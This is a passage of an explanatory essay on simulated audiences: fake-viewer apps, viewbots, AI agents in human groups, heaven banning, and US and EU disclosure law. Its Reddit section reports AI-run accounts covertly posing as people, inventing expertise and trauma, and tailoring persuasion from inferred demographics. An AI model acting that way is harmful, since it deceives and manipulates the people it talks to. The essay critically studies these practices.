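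Students who practised with friendly listeners also came to rate their own performance more highly, and Kroczek and Mühlberger suggest that this belief made them more confident in the seminar. However, students who practised with bored listeners rated themselves just as highly after the real talk (75 out of 100, against 73 for the friendly group). The instructors found them less confident, which was the only difference they saw between the groups, and the students' own ratings did not show it.

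The virtual listeners' behaviour was also fixed in advance. They would have nodded whatever the speaker said, so they could encourage the speaker but not point out what to improve. This may be why confidence changed and rhetorical quality did not. A language model can respond to what the speaker says, as in the study by Chang and colleagues, but they did not go on to study their participants in front of a real audience.

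Earlier trials suggest that specific feedback matters. *Probing Experts' Perspectives on AI-Assisted Public Speaking Training* (Fourati, Barkar and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of a virtual audience called Cicero. In the 2015 study, experts judged that it had improved users' overall performance. In the 2022 study, with 57 people, confidence, eye contact and fluency improved only when users also received a personalised feedback report after speaking. The paper also describes a trial with 180 people of a system that assessed slides, gaze and pauses. Experts found a significant but small improvement.

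Fourati and colleagues interviewed 16 public-speaking trainers and held two focus groups about commercial AI tools. The trainers thought software could handle repetitive, technical exercises and leave coaches more time for higher-level skills. They wanted feedback that was personal, easy to understand and carefully selected, and they preferred combining human coaching with AI exercises. These preferences fit the evidence from Cicero and the complaint of the two creators who found too many personas exhausting. According to Fourati and colleagues, the companies behind the tools do not explain how they turn measurements such as speaking pace into advice, and have published no evaluations of whether the tools work.

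Two planned randomised trials may provide more controlled evidence on anxiety. *Virtual reality exposure therapy with graded interviewer reactions for public speaking anxiety* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test virtual interviewers with university students. *Immersive virtual reality for reducing public speaking anxiety in students* (Colella, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial planned for a university counselling service. To learn whether a language model adds anything, researchers could repeat the seminar experiment with four groups: one practising in an empty hall, one with listeners who nod regardless of the talk, one with simulated listeners who respond to it, and one with a few classmates. All the students would then give their talks to a real class, and instructors who didn't know how each student had practised would rate them.

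## What happens when simulated approval is taken for real?

Performers who practise in front of simulated listeners know that the applause doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. Someone else who sees the same comments or viewer count may not know this, and may treat them as social proof. How much that person should believe the comments depends on what produced them.

### Twenty comments, one opinion

A favourable comment is evidence of a video's quality only if a bad video would have been less likely to receive it. In an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a bicycle repair video is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that 60% of viewers would approve of a reliable video and 40% of an unreliable one. Each approval multiplies the odds that the video is reliable by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If twenty viewers judge the video separately and all approve, the reader should multiply the odds by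 1.5 twenty times.

Suppose one model writes all twenty comments. Even if it judges videos as well as a viewer does, it may form one opinion and repeat it in all twenty. The first comment then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the other nineteen leave the odds unchanged. If the developer has told the model to write praise, the first comment doesn't change the odds either.

| Source of the twenty approvals | Odds that the video is reliable | Probability |
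|---|---|---|
| Twenty people who judge separately | about 3,300 to 1 | 99.97% |
| One model that judges once and repeats itself | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| One model told to praise every video | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Real viewers fall between the first two rows, because they share tastes and read each other's comments. If people rate a video on a scale and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* ratings is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Twenty ratings are therefore as accurate as about seven independent ones when the correlation is 0.1, and little more than one when it is 0.9. Personas may change the wording of simulated comments without lowering this correlation much. Pohl and colleagues' simulated people agreed far more than real people did about which arguments were convincing.

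People also become less independent when they can see what others have chosen. In *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, Haldar describes experiments with an artificial music market. The researchers measured a song's quality by how well it did among listeners who chose independently. When listeners could see others' choices, the best songs never failed completely and the worst never became big hits, but the others could reach almost any level of success.

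### One random upvote

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor measured how far the influence of a single false vote can spread on a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly selected some of 101,281 comments and added a positive or negative vote to each one selected.

The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. If 50 in every 1,000 people would normally upvote a comment, 66 would do so after a false upvote. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that only random assignment could show that the false upvotes caused this, because a comment with many early upvotes may simply be good.

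No language model was involved, but the false upvote was a simple simulated social signal because it did not reflect anyone's opinion of the comment. The votes that followed came from real people, so a site that later found and deleted the false vote would still have the real votes it had attracted.

An early upvote might raise a comment's score without changing anyone's mind, for instance by attracting people who upvote nearly everything. The researchers could check this because they observed the same users repeatedly. Taylor reports little evidence that the false votes attracted a different kind of voter, and concludes that changed opinions accounted for at least part of the effect.

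Unlike false upvotes, false downvotes had no net effect. They led some people to vote the comment down, but others corrected for this by voting it up. According to MIT News, herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". Duncan Watts, who has studied social influence, asked whether the difference between upvotes and downvotes was specific to this site, whose users may have been inclined to be positive.

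A second experiment suggests that the effect of upvotes isn't limited to one site. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a program Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran for five months. Every two minutes, it picked a new Reddit post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Across 93,019 posts, a single vote had a large effect on the score four days later. But votes on Reddit also affect how prominently a post appears, so some of the extra votes may have come from more people seeing it.

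### The crowd on the phone

Parallel Live and Famefy are phone apps that imitate a live broadcast. They show a viewer count, comments and hearts over the phone's camera picture, as TikTok or Instagram would, but they don't broadcast to anyone. 404 Media tested both apps and found that the artificial viewers responded to what the reporter said aloud. Parallel Live also let the reporter trigger particular comments by tapping different parts of the screen, and Famefy sold extra viewers and imaginary gifts from them.

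In one promotional video, an influencer called ItsPoloKidd tells a woman in a bar that 20,000 people are watching him live. She asks if he is rich, he says yes, and they leave together. Ethan Keiser, who created Parallel Live, says in his own videos that a model kissed him because she thought he was a celebrity. He also says that a club manager invited him into the VIP section after seeing his viewer count.

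These stories come from people promoting the app, who may have staged the scenes. In another video, Keiser appears to call the rapper Drake through the app. 404 Media traced the footage to an old livestream and found no such feature in the version it tested. The videos show how the promoters want people to use the app, but they are poor evidence that it works on strangers.

An attempt to pass off simulated viewers as real depends on onlookers not seeing the app's disclosure. Parallel Live's App Store page presents the app as practice for public speaking, offers paying users up to 100,000 viewers, and states that these viewers "do not represent real people". Famefy's page has a similar disclaimer, but people looking at the user's screen see neither page.

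Many owners probably aren't trying to fool anybody. One Famefy reviewer uses the app to make pretend videos about getting ready to go out, much as other people talk to a mirror. But another reviewer, who sings, wrote that the app's insulting comments made them cry even though they knew AI had written them.

A large audience on a screen used to be fairly good evidence of fame because it was hard to fake. Suppose ten people in a city really broadcast to 20,000 viewers each, and another ninety use an app to look as if they do. If they all show their screens equally often, only one in ten of the screens a stranger sees is genuine. A stranger who knows this should no longer be impressed, and the ten real broadcasters lose one way to prove they are popular.

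### Bots that join the chat

Some streamers use viewbots, programs that connect to a stream to raise its viewer count. Stronskaya, in *The Hidden Cost of Fake Viewers*, summarises a white paper by the analytics company Streams Charts and the marketing agency Audiencly. The white paper estimates that suspicious streams generated more than 30 million fake hours of viewing on Twitch in the second quarter of 2025, and nearly 20 million on its rival Kick. The Twitch figure works out to an average of about 14,000 fake viewers at any moment during the quarter.

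More than 41,000 Twitch channels averaging 50 or more viewers had at least one suspicious stream, but only about a tenth of these channels showed persistent signs of viewbotting. A single suspicious stream is weak evidence against a streamer, because someone else may have sent the bots.

Streams Charts sells tools for analysing streams, so it benefits if clients worry about fake viewers. In August 2025, before the white paper came out, Twitch told the news site Dexerto that third-party figures were incorrect, according to *Twitch responds as viewbots rival Netflix viewership*. Stream Hatchet, another analytics company, found that the number of channels with suspicious streams fell, by up to 40% in some cases, after Twitch took action that summer.

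Some viewbots now simulate chat and use AI to answer questions, according to the white paper, which does not estimate how many do so. Tubefilter's *As Twitch tries to crack down on viewbots* (2025) lists nonsensical chat as a sign of viewbotting, along with sudden jumps in traffic and viewer numbers that follow a straight line. A language model can avoid nonsensical chat by writing sensible comments about the game. People watching the stream would then have to judge from the traffic, which they usually can't see in much detail.

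Twitch has begun to penalise streamers for viewbotting, as well as trying to detect the bots. Engadget's *Twitch has new penalties for streamers caught viewbotting, CEO says* (2026) reports that the company has planned since May 2026 to cap the displayed viewer count of persistent offenders, based on their past genuine traffic. Its chief executive, Dan Clancy, said that viewbot companies quickly update their products whenever Twitch improves its detection. Some users worried that people could send bots to a small streamer they dislike to get that channel capped.

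Bots may also operate through genuine accounts. *Malicious Twitch extension leaked 31,000 user tokens* (The News International, September 2026) reported that a browser add-on had sent the access tokens of nearly 31,000 Twitch users to a commercial bot operator. These tokens let a program use an account without its password. If the operator used the accounts to watch or chat, the fake viewers would have the names and histories of real people.

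Generated comments are a problem outside live video too. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how the social network X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. To measure how much fake activity influences people, researchers have to control what those people see, because the amount of activity isn't a measure of its influence.

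### Groups of people and agents

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and AI agents into the same groups. This is a different team from the one that studied Kuaishou users. They recruited 127 people from Chinese universities. Each group had 24 members, and everyone looked at the same abstract figure made of simple shapes.

In each of 40 rounds, the software paired the members at random. Both partners described the figure in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers paid the human participants more the more similar the sentences were. The participants knew the group might include AI agents, but not how many, if any.

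After the last round, the researchers measured agreement as the average similarity of the group's descriptions. A score of 1 would mean that all the descriptions had the same meaning.

| Share of AI agents | People | Agents | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
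| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

Agreement rose slightly with three agents, fell when agents made up a third or half of the group, and recovered when they were the majority. Chen and colleagues explain this by who adapted to whom. The three agents seemed to move towards the people's way of describing the figure, though with so few agents the difference was not significant. In the three groups with more agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents' wording than the agents moved towards theirs. When agents made up a third or half of the group, people and agents favoured different wordings. With 18 agents, the six people largely adopted the agents' wording.

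The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents reached similar levels of agreement but described the figure differently. The mostly human group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the mostly artificial group used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The mostly human group scored 0.80 and the other group 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world.

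The agents had an advantage before anyone had interacted. They all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's were. They also changed their wording less between rounds. A person who met five agents in a row might have thought that five partners had independently seen triangles and squares, when all five descriptions came from one model.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran another group in which one-third of the members were agents, but used a smaller model that was less consistent from round to round. Agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.725. By contrast, telling the agents to stick to their own wording lowered agreement by a further 9.6%. The agents' consistency therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

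The researchers also tested whether people resisted wording they thought was machine-made. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their past exchanges, guessed whether the partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They were less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, by about 0.46 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for how similar the description was to their own and to the rest of the group's.

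Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop. Someone might have disliked a description because it was a list of shapes, and guessed for the same reason that an AI wrote it. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to label identical descriptions at random, as psychologists did with supportive messages. In the group with 75% agents, people were more willing to adopt wording they attributed to AI, but there were only six of them. They also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did, even though they had helped to produce it.

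The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one group for each share of AI agents. The music-market experiments show that groups can reach very different outcomes by chance, so a second all-human group might have reached a different level of agreement. The 24 members of each group had also been copying one another for 40 rounds, so they don't count as 24 separate pieces of evidence about the effect of its AI share. The rise and fall in the table may be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated with many groups.

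Chen and colleagues relate the results to fears that coordinated agents could create the appearance of grassroots agreement. The game gives only limited support for that concern, because players earned money for matching their partners and had no prior opinion about the figure to defend. Someone who started writing "triangle" to earn more money adopted the group's wording but may not have changed any belief. People may be less willing to go along with a group on a question they care about.

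### Invented lives on Reddit

A covert field experiment did involve topics that people cared about. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 AI-operated accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments without revealing that an AI wrote them. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and Reddit then banned the accounts.

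*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments, from 33 of the accounts, that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity or life experience in the first person, such as "I work in tech". Forum members particularly objected to claims of professional expertise and personal trauma. For some comments, the AI had also inferred the other person's age, gender, ethnicity or politics from past posts and adjusted its argument accordingly.

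Nearly all the comments included some claim to authority. About 75% referred to outside sources such as laws or research, 65% appealed to personal experience, and only 4% mentioned formal credentials. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most arguments written by people contained no such claim, but those studies covered other discussions, so the subjects may account for some of the difference. A language model also did the coding. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors.

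An invented experience misleads in the same way as an invented vote. Readers give weight to a story from someone who has worked in a hospital because real events shaped it. When a model makes up the job, no such events happened, and the model could just as easily invent a different life story to support the opposite conclusion. The argument may still be sound, and readers can check a law or study it cites, but they cannot check the experience.

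Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. Publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account, so some people said at the time that an AI-written comment had changed their minds. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the comments' wording, so their analysis can't show whether the invented identities caused these changes or whether the changes lasted. Forum members also pointed out that the researchers couldn't be sure they were always dealing with humans.

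The experiment also didn't test the effect of a false crowd. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so each account usually acted as a single persuasive stranger. Twenty accounts agreeing in the same discussion might be more convincing, or they might look suspicious.

### Thirty strangers and one real user

In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) had 122 participants each spend ten minutes alone on a site resembling X, where 30 AI agents had already discussed a universal basic income. Participants could like, share and comment on posts, but the agents wrote nothing new during those ten minutes.

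Some participants saw agents that had argued emotionally and taken extreme positions, while others saw agents that had been moderate and willing to express doubt. The site also varied its recommendations, so that 70%, 50% or 30% of the recommended posts favoured a basic income. Participants gave their opinion of the policy before and after using the site. They also described the debate on a scale from 1 to 5.

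| What participants reported | Extreme agents | Moderate agents |
|---|---|---|
| The debate was polarised | 4.46 | 3.35 |
| The debate was emotional | 3.58 | 2.44 |
| People expressed uncertainty | 2.07 | 2.90 |

The artificial crowd strongly affected how participants saw the debate, and it also affected how much they commented. They wrote an average of 0.28 comments among the extreme agents and 0.77 among the moderate ones. A hostile simulated crowd might therefore keep some real people out of a discussion without persuading them of anything. However, both averages are low, and people with firmer opinions may react differently, since most participants had moderate views.

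Participants' opinions of a basic income did not change significantly with either the agents' tone or the mix of recommended posts. The largest shift, 0.41 points against the policy, came when extreme agents appeared with mostly negative posts. That group had about 20 people, and the test for an effect specific to this combination was not significant either. The shift is worth testing again, but it doesn't show that the simulated crowd changed participants' minds.

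The lack of a significant result is also weak evidence. On average, participants' opinions moved about 0.14 points further against the policy among extreme agents than among moderate ones. With about 60 people in each condition, a study would miss a real difference of that size more often than it would detect it. Donkers and Ziegler also had no group that stayed off the site, so they could not compare either kind of crowd with no crowd at all.

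The instructions made clear that this was an experiment, and the researchers fully explained the agents afterwards. One participant said all the messages seemed to be AI-generated because they were so similar in style and content. People who believed they were reading the views of 30 other people might have reacted more strongly. But someone on a real platform can also notice the same repetition and become suspicious.

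### From a vote to public opinion

The upvote experiments show that a false signal can change how real people vote. Chen and colleagues' game suggests that agents can change the wording a group settles on, and Donkers and Ziegler's site changed what people thought a debate was like. None of these studies followed anyone's beliefs for weeks or months. To predict that simulated crowds will shift public opinion, we have to assume that enough people will see them and take them for real. We also have to assume that those people will change their beliefs as well as their votes, and that the changes will last through conversations with friends, later news and opposing campaigns.

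Some of these assumptions are open to doubt, with good reason. Readers of the news site corrected false downvotes and did not herd at all on several subjects. A laugh track persuades people less when they know it is a recording, and participants in the description game were wary of wording they thought came from an AI. Jaidka and Ahmed also cite reports of covert influence campaigns that used language models and failed to gain attention. Many of the posts on a platform full of bots may therefore go unread.

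The sceptical case also has gaps. Investigators know most about the campaigns they caught, which may be the less skilful ones. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that even modest average effects matter when messages are so cheap to produce. An effect of half a percentage point would be hard to detect in a study of 122 people but could decide a close vote. But the effect would have to last until the vote and stay the same when millions of people see such messages and know that many are fake.

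People also act on what they believe others think, even if their own opinions stay the same. A shopkeeper who supports a new cycle lane may keep quiet at a meeting after reading two hundred generated comments against it. A council that sees the same comments may drop the plan, even though nobody's opinion of cycle lanes has changed. None of these experiments tested whether simulated comments have this effect, although the smaller number of comments among Donkers and Ziegler's extreme agents is consistent with it.

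Suspicion would protect people from false approval, but it would also make them discount real approval. Audiencly's marketing manager, Sima Spielmann, says in Stronskaya's article that many brands have hesitated to pay for advertising on live streams because of uncertainty or bad experiences with inflated figures. Her agency arranges such advertising, so it has an interest in restoring confidence. If she is right, streamers with real audiences are already losing income because advertisers can't tell which viewers are real.

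## What should people be told about a simulated audience?

A label would help advertisers tell simulated viewers from real ones, but it would answer only some of the objections to simulated audiences. Suppose a singer uses an app to perform new songs to a simulated crowd. A clear label would protect her from being deceived into believing the crowd is human, and would protect a club owner if she showed him the viewer count as proof of her popularity. It would do less to stop her from thinking the viewers care about her, which the app may encourage by, for instance, telling her that her fans have missed her. And it would do almost nothing for a real band's fans if the developer modelled the crowd on them and so spoke in their name without their agreement.

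### Where the notice appears

The App Store pages for SocialAI and Parallel Live both disclose that the audiences are artificial. Friendly Apps describes SocialAI's followers as "simulated fictional characters", and Parallel Live is described as "a simulation and entertainment application". These statements come near the end of each sales text, but the words "AI followers" and "AI-generated fans" appear near the top. Someone who reads either page before installing the app should know that its audience isn't real.

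But a club owner who sees 20,000 viewers on the singer's phone would have to ask which app she is using, find its page and read to the bottom.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a stricter standard for a clear notice. Its rule on consumer reviews, attached to its *Warning Letter* (2025), requires a disclosure in interactive media to be "unavoidable". A notice fails if people have to click a link or hover over an icon to see it, or if anything else in the communication contradicts it. The FTC applies this definition only to company insiders who review their own products, so it doesn't bind livestream apps, but it is still a useful standard. For the club owner, an App Store notice fails it because he would have to go looking for the notice, and because the screen in front of him contradicts the notice by imitating a real broadcast.

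A permanent label across the picture reading "simulated viewers" would be sufficient disclosure. The app would work just as well for someone practising a speech, but it would be useless to anyone trying to impress a stranger with a fake audience.

Even when everyone reads a notice that the audience is simulated, people still respond to it socially. Yu and colleagues, who studied SocialAI, found that users moved back and forth between treating the followers as a tool and as company. One participant felt pressure to post although she knew the followers were AI. Reminding her would probably not have relieved that pressure, but fewer follow-up questions from the followers might have.

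Telling people that no human wrote the comments may not be enough. One public commenter in the same study feared that advertisers would pay to have SocialAI's followers mention certain products. A user could know that every follower is artificial and still not realise that a company had paid for a recommendation. Similarly, someone rehearsing a speech needs to know whether the simulated listeners could have responded negatively.

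### Why a seller might prefer a faint label

In most of the label experiments, people valued a supportive message less when they thought an AI had written it. This gives a company that sells support a reason to make its label easy to miss.

Suppose 1,000 people try an app that costs $5 a month. If they all notice the label, 100 subscribe, and if none of them do, 130 subscribe (the figures are invented). With a prominent label that 95% of people notice, about 102 would subscribe. With a faint one that 20% notice, 124 would, bringing in about $110 more a month. Both labels could use the same words, so a rule that only requires a label would let the company choose the faint one and earn the extra money.

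A regulator could instead require the company to show that most new users know who is replying to them. This requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. In one of the label experiments, nearly a third of participants could not recall their instructions, even though the researchers had no reason to hide the label.

A company that sells practice has the opposite incentive towards its own users. Parallel Live advertises "zero judgment", which appeals only to people who know that nobody is watching. Some of Kim and colleagues' concert viewers also found it relaxing that nobody was watching, and the researchers plan to study how disclosure affects participation. But a customer who wants to know that the audience is simulated may also want to hide this from other people. One Parallel Live reviewer praised the updates for making the AI "seem more believable". A more believable AI makes practice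 more realistic, but it also makes the screen more convincing to a stranger.

### The defence from fiction

People have long enjoyed the company of invented people, such as characters in novels. A football video game may have a cheering crowd that nobody takes for real. An adult who pays for a simulated crowd is buying a similar pleasure. SocialAI is rated 18+, and its users can leave whenever they like. Anyone who wants to forbid it would have to explain why a crowd in a chat window is worse than one in a game, and why adults should not decide this for themselves.

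Regulators already make allowances for fiction. According to FTC staff guidance, actors who praise a product in an "obviously fictional dramatization" are not giving testimonials. European law does not require a notice when it is obvious that someone is interacting with an AI. The European Commission's draft guidance gave video game characters as a possible example, according to the law firm Covington. Avatars in immersive environments might not qualify, presumably because a user could take one for another person.

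This is a good defence of an app whose user knows what it is, but it doesn't cover people who don't know. The woman who looks at a stranger's phone in a bar, for example, has not chosen to take part in a fiction.

Many viewers know that comedies use recorded laughter, but they may not know whether a particular laugh came from an audience watching that episode. In studies of canned laughter, people were influenced less when they knew the laughter was recorded, so laugh tracks probably work better because viewers are unsure. Most people tolerate them because the worst result is that someone laughs at a weak joke. That would not excuse simulated approval that persuades someone to buy a medicine or hire a singer.

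An adult's choice also depends on accurate claims about the product. Friendly Apps recommends SocialAI for therapy. A user could know that the followers are artificial and still be wrong about whether talking to them treats anything. A company needs evidence that the followers help, even if it tells users they are fictional.

### Heaven banning

Heaven banning is a hypothetical way to deal with a troublesome user. The platform leaves the account open but secretly hides the user's posts from everyone else and surrounds the user with approving bots. Yu and colleagues quote a commenter who imagined a version in which the user's friends still see the posts and reply. The platform would hide those replies and show the user substitutes from a model trained on the friends' old posts.

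Heaven banning has some appeal. People who know they have been banned often open another account, but a heaven-banned user has no reason to. Other users no longer have to read the abuse, and the abuser gets plenty of attention. If only people's feelings mattered, it would be hard to say who is harmed.

However, the banned user loses a great deal even if she never finds out. Suppose she posts that her dog is missing. Fifty simulated followers send sympathy, but nobody looks for the dog. She also can't appeal a penalty she doesn't know about, or learn that her earlier posts upset people. In the version with imitated friends, a real friend might write that he is worried and ask her to call, and the platform would replace his message with a joke in his style.

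The defence from fiction fails here because heaven banning works only while the user is unaware of it. SocialAI still has something to offer users who know the replies come from AI. If a platform told a banned user that nobody could see her posts, that the replies came from AI and that she could appeal, it would be combining an ordinary ban with a copy of SocialAI. That would be odd, but it would not deceive her, even if the software and comments were identical to those used in heaven banning. The platform would still need the friends' permission to imitate them.

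Secret heaven banning would also harm people who were never banned. Suppose a platform heaven bans 1,000 of its million users, who then receive only approval, and that one in fifty of the others, or about 20,000 people, also receive only approval, but from real friends. If the practice became known, all 21,000 would have reason to wonder whether their friends were real, although for about 20 in 21 of them they would be. One commenter thought that constant praise would make "anyone immediately suspicious". A careful platform would therefore add some arguments and insults, and then even people with hostile followers could not be sure that those followers were real.

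Real people already suffer from this kind of doubt. Another commenter in the same study wrote that being accused of being a bot "kind of hurt."

### Speaking for a community

Even when everyone knows that an audience is simulated, its comments can misrepresent the people it imitates. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with four models and 3,200 people in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. For each of 16 identities, such as women, Black men, millennials and people with impaired vision, members of the group answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as if they were members. The researchers then gave the models the same identities and checked whether the models' answers were closer to those of the members or the outsiders.

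For questions about what it is like to belong to a group, the researchers made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. The researchers found no such pattern for tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

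When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to fully see pictures of crowds at the border and described its views as rooted more in "sounds, words, and feelings". This reads like a sighted person's idea of blindness, in which every opinion relates to eyesight, though a blind person may discuss immigration without mentioning sight.

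Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Online text rarely identifies its author's background, and a page that mentions "a blind person" may well have been written by someone who can see. Training also rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which flattens the differences within a group. The models tested date from 2023, and two of them were very small, so these counts may not apply to current systems. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in newer models trained the same way, but make no such claim about other training methods.

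The result for White people shows that models also misportray groups that aren't marginalised. These counts alone therefore don't show that misportrayal is harmful, so Wang and colleagues turn to history. Researchers have sometimes tested sighted people in blindfolds when they could have asked blind people. Carers and relatives have argued for medical treatment of autism, while autistic people's own requests for inclusion and less stigma went unheard. Using a simulated audience could repeat this mistake. A video-maker who has read thirty comments from simulated blind viewers may feel that they have consulted blind people, and so never ask any.

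Labelling those comments as AI-generated would not solve this, because readers still couldn't tell whose point of view the comments resemble. Wang and colleagues suggest some partial remedies. Giving the model a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did. Developers can also describe a persona's behaviour or politics instead of its identity, or raise the temperature for more varied answers. Wang and colleagues accept that simulated participants may be worth using in a pilot study, or when the questions would distress real people.

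Kim and colleagues' simulated concert audience could also give viewers a wrong impression of a real fandom. The simulated fans spoke as Orbits, the name for fans of the group LOONA. The fan from Bangkok wrote mostly in emojis, and the one from Manila was loud and often used capitals. There was only one fan from each place, so viewers might assume that other fans there behave the same way. Kim and colleagues say such systems should disclose that they use AI and respect the norms and identities of the communities they simulate. No Orbits took part, so the study didn't test whether they would recognise themselves in the simulated fans.

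Designers can't get consent from a fandom as they could from one person, because no one can give it on behalf of the whole group. They could ask some members to review the personas and give others a way to object.

A celebrity can refuse to let a bot imitate them. One Parallel Live reviewer was pleased to invite a bot version of Ariana Grande to the stream. According to FTC staff, a business would break the review rule if it used a celebrity's avatar to praise a product without the celebrity's permission and reasonable consumers would think the endorsement was real. That guidance doesn't cover an avatar that praises the user's singing.

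### American and European law

The FTC's rule, which took effect in October 2024, forbids businesses to write or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists. It also forbids anyone to buy or sell "fake indicators of social media influence", which include followers, views, likes and comments generated by bots. This second ban applies only if the buyer or seller knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake. It also covers buyers only if they misrepresent their own influence for a commercial purpose, and sellers only if their customers can use the indicators that way.

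Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's December 2025 letter, but individuals can't sue under the rule. The FTC acted against such sales before the rule existed. Its first case ended in 2019, when Devumi, which sold fake followers and likes, settled for $2.5 million, according to Frey, Gonzalez and colleagues.

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain it. A company that offers an AI system under its own name must design it so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*,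 people must learn that they are interacting with AI from the start of the first interaction. A company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The company must also mark generated text, sound and pictures so that software can detect them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, a deadline that has now passed.

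The two sets of rules would probably apply as follows.

| Situation | FTC rule | Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses an app that openly provides artificial followers | No breach if the followers are only for the user | The company must inform the user, unless it is obvious, and mark the text |
| The user shows the viewer count to a stranger | Applies only if there is a commercial purpose | The user has no duty if the use is personal |
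| A business runs a covert account that praises its product | Forbidden as a fake review or testimonial | The system must reveal that it is an AI when it converses with people |
| A covert account argues about politics | Does not apply without a commercial purpose | The same duty applies, and the operator may have to label the text |

The bystander has the least protection, because a man who uses a false viewer count to flirt is not doing business. If he used it to win a sponsor, the FTC's rule might apply to him, and perhaps to the company that sold him the viewers. The company could answer that it sells the viewers for practice and tells its customers they are artificial.

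European law gives the woman in the bar little more. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidance, reports that someone who only receives an AI's output is not interacting directly with it. The hidden marks don't help her either, because only software can read them. The Commission also exempts short sequences of numbers from marking, which seems to include the viewer count.

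This changes if the man regularly earns money from such videos, because the Act then treats him as a professional user, who must label deepfakes. Deepfakes include video that resembles a plausible event and would falsely appear authentic, so a clip of an invented live broadcast might count as one.

The same Mondaq summary lists bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50 can cover. A company outside Europe also has to comply if people in the EU use its system's output. Secret heaven banning would therefore probably be illegal in the EU, because the bots would converse with a user who didn't know they were bots. The separate duty to label text on matters of public interest applies only to text that someone publishes to inform the public, and not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A website that only hosts other people's comments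 has no duty to label them.

Some American states have their own laws. California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. The law would cover an undisclosed bot account that campaigns in an election, but not a man showing his phone to a stranger or most arguments on a discussion forum.

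### Experiments without consent

The accounts in the covert Reddit experiment were not selling anything, and Article 50 did not yet apply. The researchers were bound mainly by Reddit's rules and the standards of their profession. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, they contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The study's principal investigator received a formal warning, and the draft paper is no longer available.

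Deception alone doesn't explain this reaction. Psychologists who study supportive messages also lie to participants about whether a person or an AI wrote a message, but those participants have agreed to take part in a study. The Reddit users had not agreed to take part in one, and the researchers also used AI to infer personal details about them and told the model not to prioritise ethical considerations when it argued.

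Testing whether an AI's personalised arguments persuade people does not require experimenting on forum members who have not agreed to take part. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a randomised trial in which participants who debated an AI that personalised its arguments changed their opinions more than participants who debated humans. The researchers could reply, with some truth, that people who know about an experiment are on their guard, so only a secret one can measure covert persuasion.

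Labeling each account as AI would not have answered every objection either. Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure rules alone are not enough, because they do not address how an AI makes itself seem credible. A reader who sees "AI" next to a comment still doesn't know that the system has guessed her age and politics and tailored its argument to them.

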